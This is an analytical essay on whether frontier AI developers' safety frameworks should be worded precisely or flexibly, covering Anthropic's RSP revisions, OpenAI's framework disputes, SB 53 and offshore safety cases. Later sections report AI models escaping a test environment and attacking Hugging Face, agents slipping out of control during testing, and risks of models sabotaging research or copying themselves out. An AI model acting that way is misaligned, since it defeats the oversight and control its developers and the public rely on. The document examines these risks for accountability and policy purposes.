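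These changes support the claim that early commitments are often wrong, but not that exact commitments trap companies, because the companies changed their commitments. Google DeepMind replaced its framework three times in 23 months. It has also made some of its wording more exact as it learned more. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels.

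Companies can also remove parts of a policy that they later need. Anthropic had been assessing cyber operations without a formal threshold, and its February revision removed the references to them. By contrast, OpenAI had a written Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which its Astra model met about six months later.

RAND judges that its highest security level is not yet possible, which raises a different kind of problem. A developer that promised to reach that level by a fixed date would have to break its promise or stop work. The difficulty comes from how strict the target is, since a vague promise to keep out the most capable state attackers would be just as hard to fulfill.

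With RAND's levels, a developer can set an exact goal and still choose its methods freely, as Anthropic does with its misuse filters. Each level describes the attackers that security should stop, and RAND lists measures that might help. Google DeepMind adopts the goals but not the lists, citing RAND's warning that the measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It can therefore replace an outdated measure without changing the level of protection it aims for.

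### Weighing a fixed measure against discretion

An exact promise might be wrong, but a developer still has to compare it with what would happen without one.

Suppose a developer can promise a fixed safety measure now or keep the discretion to choose one later. The fixed measure gains 10 points of safety if it turns out to be right. If it is wrong, it loses 6 points because the developer has wasted staff and money on it. Discretion gains 10 points if the developer uses it well and nothing otherwise.

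Let *p* be the chance that the fixed measure is right and *q* the chance that the developer uses its discretion well. On average, the fixed measure gains 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 16*p* − 6 points, and discretion gains 10*q*. The fixed measure is therefore better when *p* is greater than (10*q* + 6)/16.

If the developer uses discretion well 40 per cent of the time, the fixed measure is better when its chance of being right exceeds 62.5 per cent. That threshold rises to 87.5 per cent if the developer uses discretion well 80 per cent of the time, and falls to 44 per cent if the developer does so only 10 per cent of the time.

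Defenders of imprecise commitments usually stress that immature science lowers *p*. They also need *q* to be fairly high, which is harder to show when a company has a valuable model ready to release. Immature science can also lower *q*. Waiting helps only if the developer learns something useful in the meantime, and a developer that can't identify a good test today may still be unable to when the model is finished.

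The example also favors discretion because it assumes that using it badly does no harm. If a developer used its discretion to release a dangerous model, the result could be much worse than wasted effort. If bad discretion also loses 6 points, the fixed measure is better whenever *p* is greater than *q*.

### Safety margins and review dates

Uncertainty about where the danger begins can be a reason to act early instead of leaving the decision open. A developer could set an exact threshold well below the level it fears and add safeguards when a model reaches that threshold. DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to provide such a buffer, and the company says it may test more often if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. Anthropic reasoned the same way when it activated ASL-3.

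A safety margin will sometimes lead the developer to restrict a harmless model. It also helps less when a test measures the wrong thing. For example, if a written exam doesn't show whether a model can help in a laboratory, lowering the pass mark won't make it a good test.

A developer can deal with that problem by making a commitment exact but temporary. Suppose the gains and losses in the invented example occur every year for four years, and the developer reviews the fixed measure after the first year. If the measure was wrong, the developer drops it and gains and loses nothing after that. Over the four years, the fixed measure gains 40 points if it is right and loses only 6 if it is wrong, while discretion gains 40*q* on average. The fixed measure is better when *p* is greater than (40*q* + 6)/46.

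| Chance that the developer uses discretion well | Chance of being right that the fixed measure must exceed, without a review | The same, with a review after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 22% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 48% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 83% |

The review makes an exact promise much more attractive, especially when the developer is likely to misuse discretion. However, the example assumes the review always catches a bad measure. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, and its results came out about six months after it ended, so a yearly review might have had little new evidence.

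Google DeepMind now reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. In early 2025, Pistillo had reported complaints that frameworks lacked clear mechanisms for regular updates. He suggests that standards bodies maintain a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the simpler abilities a model would need before it could do something dangerous. Developers could cite this list in their frameworks, so the thresholds would be exact but outside experts could revise them. However, standards bodies often work slowly, so they might have trouble keeping up with AI.

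A developer also has to decide what happens if the review date passes without a new commitment. If the old one expires, the developer can escape its promise by doing nothing. If the old one stays in force until the developer publishes a replacement, the developer may have to use an outdated test for a while, but it has a good reason to find a better one.

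## Does flexible wording let safeguards be tightened faster?

A developer can always do more than an exact minimum requires, though defenders of flexible wording argue that exact commitments slow a developer down when it finds a better safeguard long before the next review of its framework. For example, a developer that promises to test each model for at least a hundred hours can test for two hundred without asking anyone's permission, and needs looser wording only if it wants to test for less time than it promised.

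Developers can exceed a precise minimum without breaking their commitment, so they don't need flexible wording to tighten it. Flexibility is more useful when a commitment prescribes a method. In 2024, Anthropic replaced some placeholder tests of how well its models could work on their own with tests it considered stronger. On one reading of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it should have amended the policy first, so it listed the change among a few cases where it had not fully followed the letter of the policy. A developer can avoid this problem without vague wording by promising tests "at least as demanding" as the ones it names.

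Exact wording could still delay better safeguards indirectly. It might take up staff time, require slow approvals, make companies afraid to try things they could not later drop, or make it too expensive to admit that a model is dangerous.

### Staff time

Anthropic's first RSP called for a full round of tests every three months. The company found that under this schedule, teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and improving their methods. One round finished three days late, and the company believes the delay led to better tests. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024.

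Here the fixed testing interval did take time away from better work. It was too short, so Anthropic replaced it with a longer exact interval. A promise to test "regularly" would also have let staff test more carefully, but it would have allowed them to test only once a year.

The same review of the policy's first year found that some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step before it answers. Omitting them can make a model look less capable than it is, although Anthropic thought the risk of a large error was low. More detailed instructions might have prevented the mistake. The company concluded that it needed both more flexibility and better tracking of whether it was following the policy.

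Exact wording can also protect staff time for security work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) estimated that ASL-3 security would require 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security or related tasks. A security manager could argue for more staff more easily with that figure than with only a promise of "sufficient" resources.

### Slow approval

Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 of the RSP in February 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he uses this history to answer critics who say the company can change its commitments whenever it likes. He also calls the change urgent and wishes it had happened much faster.

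The year-long wait is weak evidence that approvals delay safeguards. Anthropic made two smaller revisions during that year, about six weeks apart, and four more in the 19 weeks after version 3.0, so its board can approve changes fairly quickly. The rewrite probably took longer because it replaced most of the policy and withdrew the commitment to pause. The wait is therefore mainly evidence of how long a company takes to loosen a major promise, a process many critics would want to be slow.

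Anthropic also added a safety practice during that year without waiting for the rewrite. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every future model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 required broader Risk Reports.

Anthropic has continued to act outside the text of its RSP since then. In *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, it announced a usage policy change that widened protections against people using its models to find new ways of breaking common forms of encryption. In November 2026 it paused general releases of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported, but on 2 December it still listed July's version 3.4 as the current RSP.

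In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes the company's recent voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". The company had already begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Starting this way suits a developer that wants to try a practice before promising it, but a commitment to an exact minimum would have allowed the same steps.

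The RSP may have contributed to the November measures. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, said on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

Requiring Anthropic's board to approve tests in advance clearly would have slowed staff down. Anthropic abandoned the idea because its most accurate tests changed too often. A board could avoid this delay by approving the standard that tests must meet and letting staff choose the tests.

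### Fear of making a permanent promise

Suppose a new filter costs $1 million a year and has an even chance of being useless. If the developer can drop a useless filter after a year, its expected loss is $500,000. If the developer keeps it for five years because critics would treat dropping it as a broken promise, the expected loss is $2.5 million, and the developer might not try the filter at all.

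Karnofsky gives some support for this argument, writing that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first RSP if he had expected people to treat it as a set of binding promises. Similar caution led Anthropic not to promise early external reviews of its Risk Reports.

But the company started a review anyway, so its caution delayed the promise but not the work. Anthropic also had only "moderate confidence" that it could meet its Roadmap goal on jailbreaks. It might not have made a binding promise to meet that goal, but it still did the work.

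Developers can ease the fear of being permanently bound by a promise without using vague language. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company must either keep the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or track and report any notable changes. It can therefore drop a failed safeguard, but it has to report the change. It also promises to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, though the details may change. That promise would be more useful if Anthropic also said how it would measure strength.

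### The decision to activate ASL-3

The pressure Karnofsky felt under the old RSP suggests that a developer might also put off safeguards to avoid admitting they are needed. In May 2025, however, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4, without having decided whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

That threshold concerned help with weapons for people with basic technical training. To keep a model under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, Anthropic's staff had to show it was unlikely to reach the threshold. They had to identify the most likely ways an attacker could use the model and test it without the safety training that might hide its abilities. They also had to try as hard as a realistic attacker to get useful answers, and estimate how much further training might improve the results.

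The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then judged whether the case was good enough. If it was not, Anthropic had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then apply ASL-3 and check that the model did not need anything stronger.

Anthropic could not make that case for Claude Opus 4, so it took the precaution under a rule already in its policy. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic had anticipated that there might be a long period in which it could neither show that a model was close to the threshold nor rule it out. The rule made it easier to act because nobody had to declare the model dangerous.

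The activation therefore shows that a developer can tighten its safeguards promptly under a fairly exact policy, but not that everything in the policy should have been exact. In October 2024, Anthropic had replaced its preset tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, and many detailed ASL-3 requirements with descriptions of the result it wanted. This flexibility may have helped staff choose better tests and filters, but the policy was exact about what they had to do if they remained in doubt.

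This is only one decision, though, and Anthropic might have made the same choice without the rule. Its leaders also judged their own company's evidence, so they could have accepted a weaker argument and kept ASL-2.

Version 3.4 treats doubt differently for models that automate AI research. Anthropic counts that threshold as met "if we determine" that a model has the stated abilities or that progress has sped up enough, so doubt alone does not trigger it. This could matter soon, because such judgments are getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier and lower research threshold, but admitted that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A little more doubt would have obliged the company to act under the old rule, whereas similar doubt about the current threshold would leave it free to carry on.

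### The security change eight days earlier

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security was supposed to stop. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded any insider who had continuing access to the systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access.

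Anthropic argued that this would make little difference to the danger from weapons. It was mainly concerned that many people might use a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also said that few employees could steal the weights.

The argument is reasonable, but one thief could publish the weights and give everyone a model without filters. The timing also raises doubts, since Anthropic relaxed the standard just before having to meet it. If the staff who thought the standard covered sophisticated insiders were right, the old wording might have required temporary measures or a delay.

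Within eight days, then, Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on its models and weakened the standard that one part of them had to meet.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

A month earlier, OpenAI had added the escape clause that lets it lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release. Suppose a rival releases a model that has no filters and can help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's filters would then prevent less harm, because an attacker could use the rival's model. If those filters block many legitimate researchers, OpenAI could argue that relaxing them would help those researchers without adding much danger.

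The argument is weaker if OpenAI's model is easier to use than the rival's, or if the rival later adds filters. The clause's conditions address the risk when OpenAI makes the change, but they do not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards once the rival improves its own.

Anthropic's version at the time was easier to trigger in one way, because it did not require the rival to have released anything. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

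Neither clause directly helps a developer tighten its safeguards, which it can always do anyway. The best argument for the clauses is that a company may promise more if it has a way out. That fits what Karnofsky says about his own approach to the first RSP, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI promised more because of its clause. Anthropic's newer promise to try to match a rival's much better safeguards is more useful for tightening safeguards because a rival's improvements can trigger it.

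### Fifteen changes since 2024

The table lists the main changes that four developers have made to their frameworks since September 2023. A change is a tightening if it requires more of the developer. The last column shows whether the developer released a notable model within two weeks of the change.

| Date | Change | Direction | Release soon after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic replaced preset tests with a general argument, doubled the time between tests and added a threshold for AI research | Unclear | Yes, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
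| February 2025 | Google DeepMind made clearer which safeguards it expected at each level of danger | Tightening | Yes, an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro |
| March 2025 | Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and dropped a promise to define tests one safety level ahead | Unclear | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI added its clause on rivals | Loosening | Yes, o3 and o4-mini |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded more insiders from ASL-3 security | Loosening | Yes, Claude Opus 4 |
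| August 2025 | xAI set numerical limits | Tightening | Yes, Grok Code Fast 1 |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind sharpened its definitions of dangerous capabilities | Tightening | Minor updates only |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and added Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Loosening | Unclear; it followed Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Early April 2026 | Anthropic clarified its threshold for automating AI research | Unclear | Unclear |
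| April 2026 | Google DeepMind raised its security bar | Tightening | Unclear |
| Late April 2026 | Anthropic let its trust request external reviews | Tightening | Unclear |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear | Unclear |
| June 2026 | xAI removed its numerical limits | Loosening | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrowed its AI research threshold and guaranteed fewer staff full access to Risk Reports | Loosening | Unclear |
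| August 2026 | OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its Astra model neared a threshold | Unclear | Linked to Astra |

Some of these labels are debatable. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes but left the details of the safeguards to a later update. In May 2026, the company lowered the harm required by its threshold for new weapons from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it. But it also raised the ability required, so that a model now had to replace world-leading specialists, of whom there might be only hundreds. Depending on the model, Anthropic might cross the new threshold earlier or later than the old one.

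The table lists five tightenings, five loosenings and five unclear cases. These totals are a poor measure of how much safer or more dangerous the developers' promises became, because a change to a footnote counts as much as the end of the commitment to pause.

Five changes clearly came in the two weeks before a release, including two tightenings and two loosenings. This is too few to show a pattern. If a developer releases a model every two months, a change made without regard to release dates still has nearly a one-in-four chance of falling in the two weeks before a release.

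Changes to a framework are also a poor guide to changes in actual safeguards. Anthropic's May 2025 revision looks like a loosening, although the company activated ASL-3 safeguards that month. xAI added numerical limits, which looks like a tightening, but it soon released a model that exceeded one of them.

Of the four companies, Google DeepMind has the record that best fits the case for flexible wording. It began with a framework that its researchers said contained no commitments, and tightened it in all three revisions. Anthropic and xAI made more exact promises and later withdrew some of them. However, a framework without commitments has little room to become looser, and four companies are too few to separate the effect of wording from their other differences. A better test would measure how long each developer took to add the same safeguard, such as a filter for biological weapons, after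 it first had reason to think its models needed one.

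## What does vague wording cost in accountability?

Outsiders can measure how quickly a developer acts only if they know when it was supposed to act. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, to judge whether its plan is good enough, and to tell afterwards whether it did what it promised.

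Suppose a developer promises to "consider pausing, as appropriate" if a model turns out to be dangerous. A government preparing for such a model can't predict whether the developer will stop. A security expert can't judge whether the pause would come early enough, because the promise leaves out what would trigger it. If the developer carries on, it can truthfully say it considered pausing. A promise to pause whenever outside testers find that a model can break into a bank's network would let the government predict a pause, the expert judge its timing, and others check whether the developer kept its word, even if the promise were a poor one.

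### Grading twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risk. They graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company has stated the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths.

A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention, 50 per cent if it covered the subject with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary answer. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One researcher graded each criterion, and two more checked all the grades for consistency. They published a reason for each of the 780 grades so that readers could disagree with it.

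Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent. Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best existing score on each criterion would get 54 per cent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best existing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring and judging risks | 17% | 39% |
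| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Internal governance | 20% | 75% |

The last row weakens the case of developers that blame immature science for their vague wording. Developers can decide who may veto a release, or appoint an internal auditor, without better biology tests, and some frameworks already cover these points well. Yet the typical framework scores barely higher on governance than on measuring risks, where the science is immature. Seven of the twelve frameworks don't mention internal audit.

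But a company loses marks for leaving a subject out as well as for wording it loosely, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that the other 82 per cent of the framework is vague. Stelling and colleagues also chose a deliberately ambitious standard. They assumed in their grading that firm wording is better, so their results can't show that it makes models safer.

The grades cover only the text of the frameworks, so a careful company that writes little can score below a careless one that writes a lot. They don't reflect whether a company has set its thresholds too high, would choose weak auditors, or would keep its promises. For instance, xAI had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety document.

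Another ranking suggests that this limitation matters. Meta's framework scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind's scored 20 per cent, partly because DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence beyond the frameworks, gave DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. This gives some support to the DeepMind researchers who cared more about doing safety work than about committing to it. But someone who read only the two frameworks could not see this difference between the companies.

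SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, so it does not reflect the changes in version 3.0.

### What OpenAI's framework requires

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined whether OpenAI's wording demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action. By their reading, the framework requests tests for a small minority of AI risks and demands tests for none. It also guarantees no resources, time or independence for the people who carry out the tests.

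Coggins and colleagues found that the framework allows OpenAI's chief executive to release dangerous models unilaterally, especially if other developers release such models. A committee of the board is supposed to hold the chief executive to account, but they classify this oversight as another request.

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 per cent for the same arrangement because the committee can require reports and the board can reverse a decision. Both readings fit the text, since OpenAI gave its board these powers without promising that the board would use them. An outsider therefore can't learn from either study whether the board would stop a risky release.

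The conclusion that OpenAI guarantees nothing goes slightly too far, because OpenAI states flatly that "we do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. However, OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient, so it guarantees that it will make a decision rather than that it will apply any particular safeguard. Coggins and colleagues also cite OpenAI's 2024 release of its o1 model, despite a "Medium" rating for persuasion, as a sign of how much risk the company tolerates, but that release took place under an earlier version of the framework.

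They describe the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file". This was fair in September 2025, because no American law specifically required OpenAI to follow the framework until California's SB 53 did a few months later.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025), these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a safety report before releasing a new model and report serious incidents to the state.

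The law leaves most of the framework's contents to the developer. A developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not mislead people about its compliance.

Under SB 53, a developer can still change its framework, and even lower its standards, but if the change is material it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the law, repeats this deadline. SB 53 makes frameworks more binding, but not much more precise, strict or difficult to revise.

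The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. This uncertainty matters most when the wording is vague. If a developer promises 100 hours of testing and does 60, the state can count the hours, but if the developer promises "appropriate" testing, the state would have to persuade a court that 60 hours was too few.

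### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over the law came within weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. This was the first model OpenAI had treated as High for cybersecurity at launch under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

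GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's preset levels on all three of its hacking tests. On one of them, a set of simulated networks, it completed 80 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI did not think these results proved the model was High, because the tests were easier than real attacks, but it chose that rating as a precaution because it could not rule it out.

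OpenAI then added safeguards against customers who might misuse the model. The dispute was about separate safeguards against the model itself when OpenAI's own staff use it. A model that is good at hacking and has aims of its own could sabotage OpenAI's research or copy itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI has said that its framework could be read as requiring these safeguards before staff used any model rated High for cybersecurity.

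The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place and had therefore broken both its framework and SB 53. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

In its defence, OpenAI had said in the safety report that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a High cybersecurity rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

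But OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests models on tasks that people normally do by typing commands. The spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

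The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier and weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It added that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The safety report's evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make new discoveries after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in one test by Irregular, a security company.

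OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. It was less able to measure autonomy, yet there it relied on having no evidence that the model had the ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

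OpenAI had spent five months monitoring how its models behaved in internal use, and it took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to act against its developers. But the monitoring did not check the model's actions in real time, so it could not prevent harm. OpenAI admitted that the monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

No one has publicly ruled on who was right. California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation.

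The dispute is not a straightforward example of vague wording. OpenAI either didn't follow clear text, if Calvin is right, or drafted a fairly exact rule badly, if the company is right. In both cases, OpenAI could choose the less demanding reading because it interprets its own framework, and it announced that reading as it launched the model. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but it is uncertain whether they would treat a safety framework the same way.

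The Midas Project could make a specific allegation only because OpenAI had tied a type of safeguard to a particular rating. Google's looser wording gave critics less basis for one in the same month. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a mode that spends longer reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, reports that Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, then later said it had run additional safety tests. The public could not check those tests or tell whether Google considered the improvement "material".

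### What has happened since

OpenAI said it would make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

By then, people had questioned the same safeguards again. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misbehaving models in large-scale internal use.

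In May, OpenAI had also changed which document SB 53 obliges it to follow, naming the Frontier Governance Framework. That document does not tie protections against a misbehaving model to a cybersecurity rating. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as "exploratory". The Midas Project would struggle to make its February complaint under this text.

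The new document is stricter in other respects. It treats loss of control as a separate risk category, and it uses SB 53's thresholds for severe harm, which are far lower than the Preparedness Framework's.

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the new framework as well. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for any of its three major releases since May, including GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project interprets the new framework as a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each of four risk categories. OpenAI had rated Astra under its Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI repeated that it was confident it had complied with the law.

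The wording gives OpenAI a possible defence. OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it sets out tiers for only three of the four categories, leaving out harmful manipulation. It promises to publish details of its assessments but does not clearly promise to publish the tiers. It may have assigned them privately, so an outsider can't be sure whether it skipped the procedure or just didn't publish the results.

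California has since taken action over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for information from OpenAI and said the department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. The state sued on 16 November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations.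 OpenAI had said in August that it was adding more isolated test environments and more monitoring.

The state sued under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, as well as $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. These laws apply whether or not a company has published a safety framework, so they offer another way to hold developers to what they tell the public.

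Even so, a specific statement is easier to prove misleading than a vague one. The state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It says that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. If that is true, it clearly contradicts a claim of constant oversight.

### Why a company might promise less

SB 53 can penalise a developer for breaking a promise but does little to make it promise much. A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by making its framework vaguer or by putting its more ambitious promises in a separate document.

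Anthropic separated its legal compliance framework from its voluntary safety policy just before SB 53 took effect. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said this would be its framework under SB 53, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy" and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that differed from the law or went beyond it.

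Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the RSP because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. On this view, Anthropic put its detailed promises in the RSP, where they can't be enforced, and made only vague ones in the enforceable framework. Stelling and colleagues chose to grade the RSP because they considered it more comprehensive, which lends some support to Gallagher's comparison.

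Two months later, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. The commitment was in the voluntary policy, so withdrawing it did not alter the framework that SB 53 enforces. Having the commitment in a separate document probably made little difference to the withdrawal, because the law would have let Anthropic drop it if the company published its reasons, as it did anyway. The separation would have mattered much more if Anthropic had kept the commitment and then ignored it.

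Keeping two documents is defensible, since the threat of fines might have led Anthropic to delete its boldest goals. But readers can easily assume that the more impressive document is legally enforceable. Anthropic has already lost trust among people who thought its commitment to pause was firmer than it was.

Gallagher expects other companies to follow Anthropic's example. OpenAI published a separate framework five months after Anthropic did, but it may not have been copying, because it also needed a document for the European Union's code of practice.

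It is less clear how much the threat of a fine influenced either company. Gallagher points out that $1 million is tiny next to Anthropic's revenue, which was then approaching $20 billion a year. An official finding that Anthropic had broken a safety law would probably worry the company more, since customers and investors would hear of it and plaintiffs could cite it in lawsuits. A bigger fine might deter more violations, but it would also give developers a stronger reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate.

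### Is the lack of prescription a strength?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thinks it is arguably good that SB 53 does not prescribe what companies must do. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand the technology should lead. Tran reports that Ball and two other opponents of the stricter SB 1047 praised SB 53 as more balanced and technically realistic. Without that flexibility, California might still have no such law, and the Midas Project could not have accused OpenAI of violating one.

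Gallagher grants that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards, but objects to letting companies write the rules they are judged by. Ball's argument is strongest for tests and safeguards, which soon go out of date, and weaker for questions such as who can overrule a safety decision or whether a company must publish the risk rating it gives each model. A law could settle these questions without predicting how the technology will develop.

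OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but now wants the law to be stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that in August the company asked the state to require stronger security and monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells systems for controlling AI, warned that smaller developers would find such requirements harder to afford and that the rules could protect OpenAI from competition, though he thought the safeguards might be necessary. An exact legal duty is easier for OpenAI to accept than an exact voluntary promise, because the law would also bind its competitors.

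## What keeps flexible commitments accountable?

A law can bind every competitor without spelling out what each must do. In the early 1990s, Britain replaced detailed rules for offshore oil and gas installations with broad goals and let companies choose how to meet them. New Zealand did the same for buildings, but the results were very different.

### Offshore safety cases

On 6 July 1988, a leak on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea caused explosions that killed 167 people. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp's *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* argues that the detailed safety rules of the time had encouraged a "compliance mentality" and gave oil companies little reason to study the dangers of each platform. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators write a safety case for every installation.

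Under British regulations made in 1992, offshore operators had to show that they managed safety adequately and would reduce the risk of a major accident to the lowest level that was "reasonably practicable". That standard is loose, but operators had to prove that they had met it. Tony Barrell, who ran the new offshore division of Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that an operator could leave out a precaution only if its cost was out of proportion to the risk.

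Onshore chemical plants only had to send HSE certain information, but offshore, HSE had to accept the safety case. After November 1995, it was a crime to run an offshore installation without an accepted one. HSE needed skilled staff to make these decisions. Barrell's division grew from about 100 people in April 1991 to 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors, and the government planned to raise its annual budget from £13 million to £35 million over four years.

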